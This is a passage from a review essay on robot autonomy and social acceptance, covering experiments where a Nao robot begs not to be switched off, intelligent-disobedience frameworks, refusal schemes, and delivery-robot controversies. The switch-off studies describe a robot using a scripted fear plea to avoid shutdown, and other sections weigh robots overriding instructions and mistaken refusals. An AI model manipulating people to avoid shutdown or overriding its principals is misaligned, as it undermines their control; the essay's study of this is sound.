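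The study can't isolate the effect of proactivity because Nilgar and colleagues tested only four of the eight possible combinations of proactivity, explanations and asking permission. The robot spoke unprompted only in the video where it both explained itself and asked permission, and in the one where it did neither. If explanations and permission work especially well together, the result would look like a benefit of proactivity. Average trust was about 0.1 points higher with the proactive robot. That difference is too small and uncertain to support any conclusion except that proactivity did no obvious harm here.

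Asked when a robot should request permission, half of the participants wanted it to ask both before and during the session, and all but one of the rest wanted it to ask only beforehand. The kitchen robot could similarly ask its owner ahead of time, in private, whom it may tell about forgotten pans. It then wouldn't need to ask in front of other people or while the kitchen filled with smoke.

### A robot that asked to stay on

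In the experiments described so far, the robot did more than anyone asked. In other experiments, a robot objected to what a person was about to do to it.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, the small humanoid that handed out cookies in the New Zealand study. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of them, Nao was sociable, joking, talking about its birthday and claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it was businesslike and only recorded their answers. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the conversation.

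A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao said nothing to half of each group, but begged the rest not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. Whether Nao had been sociable beforehand had no significant effect on this choice. Those who did switch it off hesitated for different lengths of time:

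| Earlier conversation | Nao begged | Nao said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest after the sociable conversation. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of a sudden outburst that contradicted their impression of a businesslike machine. The times behind the 14.4-second average varied widely (a standard deviation of 15.4), so a few very slow people may account for much of it. People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about as long whether or not Nao objected.

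Some of the 14 people who left Nao on gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would carry on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

Horstmann and colleagues interpret the plea as a sign of autonomy that led people to treat the robot more like a person. The plea changed what people did, and six of them gave what the robot wanted as a reason for their choice. But the plea expressed both a wish and a fear, and more people mentioned the fear. It was also a request, whereas the silent robot requested nothing. If Nao had calmly asked to stay on because it was still saving data, people might have left it on without attributing any will to it beyond its task. The experiment would have needed a condition like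 this to separate respect for a robot's will from pity or ordinary helpfulness.

The robot in the experiment had no stake in the outcome, and its expression of fear was scripted. Participants' impression that it had a will therefore depended on a performance, as did the impression of intention in the film experiments with iCub.

### Has anyone repeated it?

The closest study to a replication is *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024). In it, 106 Hungarian students guided a Nao across a board of tiles or talked it through an imaginary journey. The experimenter had explicitly told them to switch the robot off at the end. When they went to do so, it asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) left it on.

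This is close to the 30% in the German study, although here leaving the robot on meant disregarding an instruction from a human. But the robot always made its plea, so the study doesn't show how many people would have left a silent robot on. Some participants may also have been confused about what to do rather than persuaded. Őrsi and colleagues had expected people who had worked with the robot as an equal to comply with its plea more often than those who had supervised it, but found no significant difference. People with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on.

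An earlier experiment had a different result. In 2007, Bartneck, Van Der Hoek and colleagues used people's hesitation to switch off a robot to measure how alive it seemed to them, in *Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do!* According to IEEE Spectrum, participants first played a game with the robot, then heard that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever, and it began to beg. Everyone switched it off, though they took almost three times as long if it had been intelligent and agreeable. The Hungarian students also had an instruction to follow, so the instruction alone can't explain why none of these participants gave in to the robot's begging.

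People can find switching off a robot unpleasant even when it says nothing. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch with interest, and then they switched it off. For half of them, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 students described this in negative terms, such as dying. For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three of 20 described it negatively. Most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The arm expressed no wish to stay on, so discomfort at switching off a robot isn't good evidence that people think they are overruling its will.

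A plea like Nao's is a poor model for a robot that has good grounds to object. It changed the minds of about a third of people but gave them no information about whether switching the robot off was a bad idea. To persuade its owner to leave the hob off, the kitchen robot should say that the pan is empty.

### The guide dog's refusal

A blind person at a crossing tells their guide dog to go forward, but the dog sees a car coming and stays where it is. Trainers teach guide dogs this skill, which is called intelligent disobedience. By refusing the command, the dog serves its handler's goal of getting across the road alive rather than a goal of its own.

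Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should have the same ability, because a strictly obedient machine can contribute only what its user already knows to ask for. Mirsky and Stone had earlier divided the reasoning into five steps, which the kitchen robot could follow when its owner tells it to turn the hob back on:

1. Know the standing objectives, such as keeping the household safe.
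2. Understand the immediate one: the owner wants the hob on.
3. Work out the plan behind it. The owner thinks there is soup in the pan and wants it hot.
4. Check whether the plan is consistent with the objectives. It isn't, because the soup has boiled away.
5. Mediate, by explaining the problem, suggesting another plan or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

The third step makes this more than a safety cut-out, which can stop the hob at a certain temperature without any information about what the owner is trying to do. The robot can tell that the owner is mistaken about the soup, so it can offer to refill the pan. It can also object early, before it would have to refuse an instruction. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot's next turn is safe but leads towards a crossing that its handler can't manage, so the robot can propose a different route. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023)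 applies the same five steps to a robot in a care home, and has it override an instruction to fetch a bag once it is certain enough of the objectives involved.

Mirsky argues that a robot disobeys its user when it refuses an instruction, even if its developers programmed it to refuse. Some people object that such a refusal isn't really disobedience, but Mirsky's view seems right. It means that a refusal may reflect a disagreement between the user and the developers.

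The guide dog example supports letting robots refuse instructions more than it supports letting them take over. If the dog wrongly refuses to move, the worst likely result is a short wait on the pavement. At a higher level of Mirsky's scale of disobedience, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a self-driving car exceeds the speed limit because a passenger is ill. If these robots have misunderstood the situation, they create a danger that didn't exist before, so they would need to be much more certain than the dog before acting.

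### Who has the last word?

A robot's refusals will often be mistaken, partly because most instructions are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 instructions are dangerous, and a robot refuses nine of them but also wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, or about 20. More than two-thirds of its refusals are then mistakes, even though it judges about 98% of instructions correctly. A mistaken refusal does little harm if the owner can resolve it in a few words. If the robot won't listen, most of the instructions it blocks will be harmless ones.

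The owner may also know something the robot doesn't. For example, cooks heat empty cast-iron pans to season them, which stops food from sticking. The robot could correctly see that the pan is empty but misunderstand why the owner is heating it.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that robots must sometimes refuse, but hold that a refusal is meaningless without reasons and that people should be able to override at least some refusals. Whether they can depends on the reason. For the kitchen robot, their scheme would look roughly like this:

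| Reason for refusing | In the kitchen | Can the owner override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The gas is cut off | No |
| Danger to the person giving the order | The owner, alone at home, wants to cook with very hot oil | Yes |
| Danger to others | Smoke would reach a baby in the next room | No |
| Danger to the robot | The flame would damage its gripper | In an emergency |
| An ethical, social or legal norm | The building bans cooking late at night | Yes |
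| Efficiency | The robot is busy with a more important job | In an emergency |

Whether a robot should refuse depends mostly on whether the instruction endangers the owner or someone else. The owner can accept the risk of burning their own hand, but not a risk to the baby. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss an older example in which a robot won't bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic, and they treat this as one of the refusals a person may most reasonably reject. Many people would want the robot to say something, but an adult who can buy beer at a shop has a strong case for objecting when their own robot won't bring them one.

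Their treatment of norms is harder to accept. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a user who understands that an order breaks a norm and accepts liability should be able to insist on it. In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. The scheme lets the user override ethical objections, but accepting liability doesn't help the people who lose their savings. The rule about danger to others would need to cover this kind of harm as well as physical injury.

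Refusals also complicate accountability. If the robot obeys and the kitchen burns, the owner can be held responsible for giving the order. But if a faulty camera makes the robot refuse to heat a sick person's food, the owner did nothing wrong, and the blame lies with the manufacturer, the software developer or whoever maintains the robot. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that owners confirm their authority and accept liability when they override a refusal. This makes responsibility clearer, but a manufacturer could exploit the rule to reduce its liability by having the robot object to almost everything.

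Mirsky also takes these concerns seriously and wants humans to keep ultimate control, but this control belongs to the designers who set the robot's thresholds, not the person in the kitchen. Mirsky proposes that researchers start with cases where the robot and its human teammates share the same objectives. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out the difficult household cases, such as the elderly man who wants to hide a skipped lunch from his daughter. Others can also exploit a robot's ability to disobey. Someone who convinced the robot that there was an emergency might get it to ignore its owner, so Mirsky calls for a second layer of safeguards around the disobedience mechanism itself.

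Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways a robot can decide which instructions to question. Engineers can give it a fixed list of orders to refuse, which is easy to explain but works poorly in situations they didn't foresee. They can have it check instructions only when something crosses a threshold, such as a low battery or a possible danger. Or the robot can check instructions at random and learn which kinds need scrutiny. The last method adapts best to a particular home, but it would make the robot's refusals hardest for the owner to predict.

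### What developers tell their models

Developers of language models face the same choice between following instructions and serving the purpose behind them. Some publish their rules, including OpenAI, which released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Its announcement of the October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values that the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and an instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values, but OpenAI also sets firm limits and keeps the models under human oversight.

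The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions like the boiled-dry pan. An owner who says "turn it back on" is normally the best authority on whether they want the hob on. But when the robot can see that they are mistaken about the soup, the instruction is weaker evidence of what they want, and the robot follows their intent by telling them about the mistake. If they then repeat the instruction, it is strong evidence again.

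Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of models, takes a similar approach. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's deeper goals as well as their literal words, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may decline to help with something it judges seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but Anthropic doesn't want it to use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. A robot that followed these rules could tell its owner it objected to being switched off, but it couldn't falsely claim to be afraid of the dark to prevent it.

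Both companies also keep some limits that no user can lift, even by accepting liability. In this respect they are stricter than Slavkovik and colleagues, and their rules would handle the phishing emails better.

These documents govern the companies' models in general and are not standards for robots. The distinction matters most when a model declines an instruction. A chatbot can usually stop halfway through an answer without leaving the user worse off, but a robot that stops while carrying a pan of boiling soup across the kitchen still has to put it down somewhere safe.

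## Does autonomy make robots less socially acceptable?

Whether autonomy makes robots less acceptable depends partly on whose acceptance researchers measure. An owner may welcome a robot that takes the initiative or refuses a dangerous order, even if the neighbours would prefer that it stay indoors.

### Customers, cooks and pedestrians

Suppose a restaurant starts delivering meals by robot. A customer who picks robot delivery in the app wants to use it. The cook who loads the robot has to work with it because the owner chose it. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb to let it pass didn't choose it, and someone across town who has only read about it may still vote for a council that would ban it.

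The standard models of acceptance apply best to the customer. The Technology Acceptance Model, from 1989, predicts whether people will use a technology based on how useful and easy to use they think it is. The later UTAUT2 adds what people close to the user think of the technology, how enjoyable it is, what it costs, what support is available and whether using it has become a habit. The Service Robot Acceptance Model, which *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* summarises, includes how human the robot seems and whether the user trusts it and feels a rapport with it.

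These models leave out the burden on the pedestrian, who has to step into the road and gets no benefit from the robot. They also give the restaurant little useful information about the cook, whose intention to use the robot hardly matters if using it is part of the job. And they don't treat the robot's autonomy as a separate factor. The earliest model was meant for technology such as office programs, which rarely do anything unasked and never refuse a command.

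*Systematic analysis* also distinguishes acceptability, a favourable judgement when people first meet a system, from acceptance, a favourable judgement after long use. Nearly all the research on autonomy shows people a video or a picture, so it can measure only acceptability.

### Astro at home and a cleaning robot in town

Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, applied UTAUT2 to Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot. They kept one in a home for two months, then made a short video showing it navigating, interacting with people and monitoring the house, as well as difficulties users might have. They analysed answers from 198 people who watched the video online. To find which of 14 beliefs and attitudes best predicted whether viewers would use the robot, they used a statistical method that reduces the weight of weak predictors to zero.

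Ease of use, trust, expected usefulness and enjoyment had the largest weights, while belief in the robot's benevolence had none. That may be because the method tends to drop predictors that overlap with others, and viewers who thought Astro was benevolent probably trusted it too. The result therefore may not conflict with the security robot experiments, in which a benevolent aim improved people's opinion of the robot. The model explained about 55% of the variation in intention among viewers whose answers the researchers had held back to test it. It can't show whether Astro's autonomy attracted people or put them off, because everyone saw the same robot.

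To study pedestrians, researchers need a different measure. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) measured "existence acceptance", or passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. They showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre high, described an encounter with it, and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average score on a 1-to-7 scale was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan.

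Both groups were therefore quite willing to have an autonomous machine around, at least a slow floor-sweeping one. The difference between the countries is less certain. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and part of it may come from how people use rating scales. The Japanese answers were closer to the middle of the scale on fear and physical threat as well as on acceptance, and they varied less on nearly every question.

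In both countries, acceptance was most closely linked to trust and to social norms, roughly whether participants thought the people around them approved of such robots. Usefulness was directly linked to acceptance only among the Germans, and fear only among the Japanese. Zeng and colleagues describe these links as causal, but the data come from a single survey, and the researchers set their algorithm to place acceptance at the end of the causal chain. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already don't want robots in town may call them useless or frightening for that reason.

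### Robots that can disregard commands

Neither survey compared a more autonomous robot with a less autonomous one. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) made this comparison with US participants. There were 176 of them, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a review of the field. Participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the other as only able to follow commands.

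People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater realistic threat (to jobs, resources and safety) and a greater identity threat (to what makes humans distinctive). They also opposed robotics research more and had more negative attitudes towards robots. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) explains that these attitudes included feeling uneasy or nervous about social and emotional interactions with robots.

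The effects were probably at least modest. If 176 people are split evenly into two groups, the group averages have to differ by at least about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

Both kinds of threat helped to explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, though realistic threats were often the stronger influence. Giving a robot a reliable stop button may reassure someone who worries about safety, but it won't reassure someone who thinks that robots make humans less special.

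Robots able to disobey also seemed a greater threat to jobs, which is odd because employers would presumably rather replace staff with robots that do as they are told. Participants may have taken the ability to disregard commands as a sign of intelligence, and expected intelligent robots to do more kinds of work. If so, some of the perceived threat came from the robots' apparent capability and would remain even if they always obeyed.

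Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, studied similar worries in a laboratory, where 125 people met a virtual-reality character that they believed represented a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness predicted how threatened they felt. People who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system.

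However, all the participants believed the system was autonomous, so the study can't show that its autonomy caused their discomfort. Many people would also dislike having a human stranger assess their personality. Given the link with control, designers could test whether people feel less threatened by an equally autonomous system if they can pause it or leave whenever they like.

### A robot that suggests music

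Stapels and Eyssel found a warmer response to autonomy. Their 163 German students read about VIVA, the companion robot with "its own needs", which is about as tall as a primary school child. In one version, it moved on command, and a short story had the user come home, say its name and ask for some music. In the more autonomous version, it moved about independently, noticed the user's nod, welcomed them home and suggested some music, which the user agreed to. The students rated VIVA from 1 to 7:

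| Rating | Less autonomous | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous | 4.18 | 4.55 |
| It is likeable | 4.76 | 5.18 |
| Its behaviour is socially acceptable | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Trust in its competence and reliability | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Trust in its goodwill | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| Mixed feelings about it | 3.96 | 4.27 |

The students liked the more autonomous robot better and trusted it no less. Stapels and Eyssel report that it also caused more mixed feelings, but that this effect was no longer significant once they adjusted for technology commitment, which is how ready and able people are to use new technology. The effect was doubtful even before that adjustment, since a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09.

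Although the students liked VIVA, only 43 of the 163 (26.4%) said they would like to live with it, and the proportion was similar for both versions of the robot. Many more (74.2%) were interested in meeting it in another study. Students with more mixed feelings about VIVA were less likely to want it at home.

When the students listed what bothered them about living with VIVA, they mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, dependence on the robot or similar losses of their own autonomy 81 times, and technical faults 77 times. Only 22 comments were in the category covering the "danger of becoming autonomous". These counts combine both versions of the robot, but they suggest the students worried more about who could see their data than about what VIVA might decide to do.

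The experiment's main weakness is that the students barely noticed the difference in autonomy. Their autonomy ratings for the two versions of VIVA differed by only 0.37 points, which was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.047). In a pilot study, 97 other students' ratings of the two stories had differed by almost two points. The more autonomous VIVA was also more polite, because only that version welcomed the user home, so some of its extra likeability may have come from its politeness.

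### Initiative and defiance

The two experiments tested different kinds of autonomy. VIVA made a suggestion and the user decided, whereas the robots in Złotowski and colleagues' video could supposedly ignore what people told them. A person could welcome the first kind and fear the second without contradiction.

This is probably the main reason the results differ, but the experiments don't prove it. In one, Americans answered questions about robots in general after watching a video. In the other, German students answered questions about a single friendly robot they had read about. The experiments also measured different things. The students might have liked VIVA and still said, if asked, that robots threaten jobs.

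Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested a kind of autonomy between these two. They described Corion, an invented software assistant, to US adults. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its goals. In one example, it abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat instead, but it didn't refuse an order. Readers clearly saw the difference. In the first experiment, they rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other version's at 12.

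In all three experiments that varied autonomy, with 2,446 participants in total, reading about the autonomous version made people see AI in general as more harmful. The effect was small, at about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and about 1% and 0.3% of the variation in answers in the two larger ones. But people who read about the autonomous version also became somewhat more inclined to agree that robots and AIs deserve respect.

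Autonomy never increased support for bans on advanced AI. This seems to conflict with the greater opposition to robotics research that Złotowski and colleagues found. But the questions about bans covered subjects such as AI-enhanced humans, and people's views on those may not depend on what one assistant does.

Stapels and Eyssel's results don't rule out that VIVA's autonomy slightly reduced trust. If the true difference were 0.28 standard deviations, as in Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment, a study of 163 people would detect it only about 43% of the time.

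The robot's appearance may matter too. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on unsettlingly human-like machines, describes an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of café robots. The robots were mechanical-looking, humanoid, or androids, which closely resemble people, and they either did limited tasks under human supervision or worked with full autonomy. People were least willing to use the android, especially when it was autonomous, and a sense of threat to human identity helped explain this. VIVA looks more like a cartoon than a person, which may have made its autonomy easier to accept.

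To separate initiative from defiance, researchers could vary both in the same experiment, as Pauketat and colleagues did with autonomy and sentience, the capacity to feel. Each participant would meet one of four versions of a home robot:

| | Waits to be asked | Makes suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Plays music when the owner asks | Suggests music, but drops the idea if the owner says no |
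| May refuse | Plays music when the owner asks, but won't turn it up at midnight | Suggests music, but won't turn it up at midnight |

If people feel threatened mainly by defiance, both robots that may refuse should seem more threatening, whether or not they make suggestions. If any independence is enough to threaten people, the obedient robot that suggests music should also seem more threatening than the obedient one that waits. All four robots would need the same greeting and skills, and the researchers would have to check separately whether participants noticed the suggestions and the refusals.

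With about 400 participants, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations from either suggestions or refusals. It would need about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting that suggestions worry people more when they come from a robot that can refuse, assuming that this increase is also 0.28 standard deviations.

Participants should also judge the robot from different positions. Half could imagine owning it, and half could imagine living next door. Those imagining themselves as neighbours might well prefer the robot that refuses to turn up the music at midnight.

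### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots now give many people their first contact with an autonomous machine they didn't ask for. In October 2026, Living Streets, a British walking charity, called for a ban on them. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the robots were already operating in seven towns and cities and were about to start in London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham. The charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with limited mobility. These figures are hard to assess because the charity didn't give the poll's sample size or dates.

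The campaign's case is mostly about space and permission. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* lists several incidents, including one in which a student couldn't get past a robot to the only dropped kerb and another in which a robot crashed into a man on a mobility scooter in Los Angeles. In Living Streets' *Our pavements are not for sale*, a campaigner argues that bicycles can already make zero-carbon deliveries, and that technology companies object to them only because they require human labour. The same criticisms would apply to a pavement robot that obeyed every command.

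It is also unclear who has agreed to the robots. In *Delivery Services*, a May answer for the UK Department for Transport, Lightwood (2026) said that the government was not involved in any pavement robot operations and had not approved them. In July, according to Business Matters, he said that existing robots operated in partnership with the local authority, but Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* says that some operate without the council's consent. The government plans to allow legal trials and has promised detailed public consultation before making any permanent rules.

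People have attacked some of the roughly 5,000 delivery robots in use in the United States. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and beat one, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento posted a video of themselves toppling and slamming one, captioned "Protecting the world from AI".

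These attacks are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Most deliveries pass without incident, and some attackers seem to want an audience or enjoy smashing things. In one survey of college students, one in five said they would consider aggression towards a delivery robot for $100, which suggests that people don't have to object to the robots on principle to attack them. Votes are better evidence, and in one Chicago ward, residents voted overwhelmingly to keep the robots from spreading to more streets.

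In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor aged 78, after she refused to let an Uber Eats robot pass. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, she had been obstructing the robots for months. She worried about delivery workers' jobs, pedestrian safety, the robots' cameras and corporate abuses of public space. She also said that people had surrendered the streets to cars long ago and shouldn't surrender the pavements to machines. Nearly all those cars had human drivers, so this objection doesn't depend on robots choosing their own actions.

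Deliveroo, which planned to start using robots in London that autumn, expects objections to fade. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, told reporters that people worry about robots in theory but find that they blend in on the street. Early reactions in Arlington, Virginia, partly support this view. Egitto (2026), in *Arlington's new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals*, reported that the robots mostly attracted curious glances and photographs in their first week or so. But the residents in Chicago voted after the robots had arrived, so living with them doesn't always win people over. People who are charmed by one robot may also become annoyed as more appear on their street.

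### A humanoid with a stranger inside

A common worry about the first humanoid robots for the home is that they have too little autonomy. 1X sells NEO, a robot meant to do household chores, for $20,000 or $499 a month. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that NEO can do only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For anything harder, an employee in the United States operates it remotely and can see and hear what is happening in the home.

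1X has tried to limit the intrusion. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner has to schedule each session and let the operator in, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter. But SMARTmania points out that blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

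With more autonomy, the robot would no longer need a stranger to operate it remotely, though it might still have cameras. For now, 1X uses the remote sessions to teach the robot new skills, so the first owners would be letting someone watch their homes partly so that later owners don't have to. The company says sharing data is optional.

Some people also see a risk in a robot that can do everything itself. In *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults' views of assistive robots, an 80-year-old participant named Gabriel feared that "we will think less, and the robots will think for us." Other participants said that robots can't replace human contact, or that a robot depends on whoever programs it. One worried that the programmer could use it to hurt people. This last fear is about a robot that obeys someone with bad intentions, so giving the robot some ability to refuse might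 reduce it.

### Would a remote driver answer the objection?

People who object to a robot often give several reasons at once, so it can be hard to tell whether autonomy is one of them. With a delivery robot, for example, one way to separate the reasons is to imagine a person steering it from an office and see which objections remain.

| Objection | Example | With a remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | The robot blocks a dropped kerb | Remains, unless the driver notices and moves it |
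| Jobs | Delivery riders lose work | Partly remains, because someone has to drive but riders still lose work |
| Privacy | Its cameras film passers-by | Remains, and someone may be watching live |
| The company | A business profits from public space | Remains |
| Autonomy | The robot can't cope with an emergency | Largely disappears, if the driver is attentive |

Most of the campaigners' complaints would still apply if a person drove each robot. But autonomy makes these problems possible on a large scale, even where nobody minds a robot choosing its own route. Without it, companies would need a driver for every robot and probably couldn't afford to put so many on the pavement.

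Objections to autonomy itself are easier to find with self-driving cars, which can do far more damage. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority about autonomous passenger vehicles, and 42% opposed them while 29% supported them. Only 17% trusted the companies to collect and analyse personal data. The most common concern, which 48% shared, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. That concern is a doubt about whether the vehicles are autonomous enough, which is different from a fear that they will disregard their passengers.

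Delivery robots have given people some reason for the same doubt. The Business Times reports that they have blocked ambulances and fallen down stairs, and that one entered an active fire zone. A robot that recognised a fire engine and moved out of its way would be more autonomous, and people would probably accept it more readily.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct control is not in itself a reason to fear a robot, and that the difficult task is to work out how much people can delegate to it. A restaurant owner doesn't control a delivery rider's every turn, but can expect the rider to notice a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb. A council deciding whether to license delivery robots could test whether a robot also notices wheelchair users by putting it in front of the only dropped kerb, having someone approach in a wheelchair, and seeing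 whether the robot moves.
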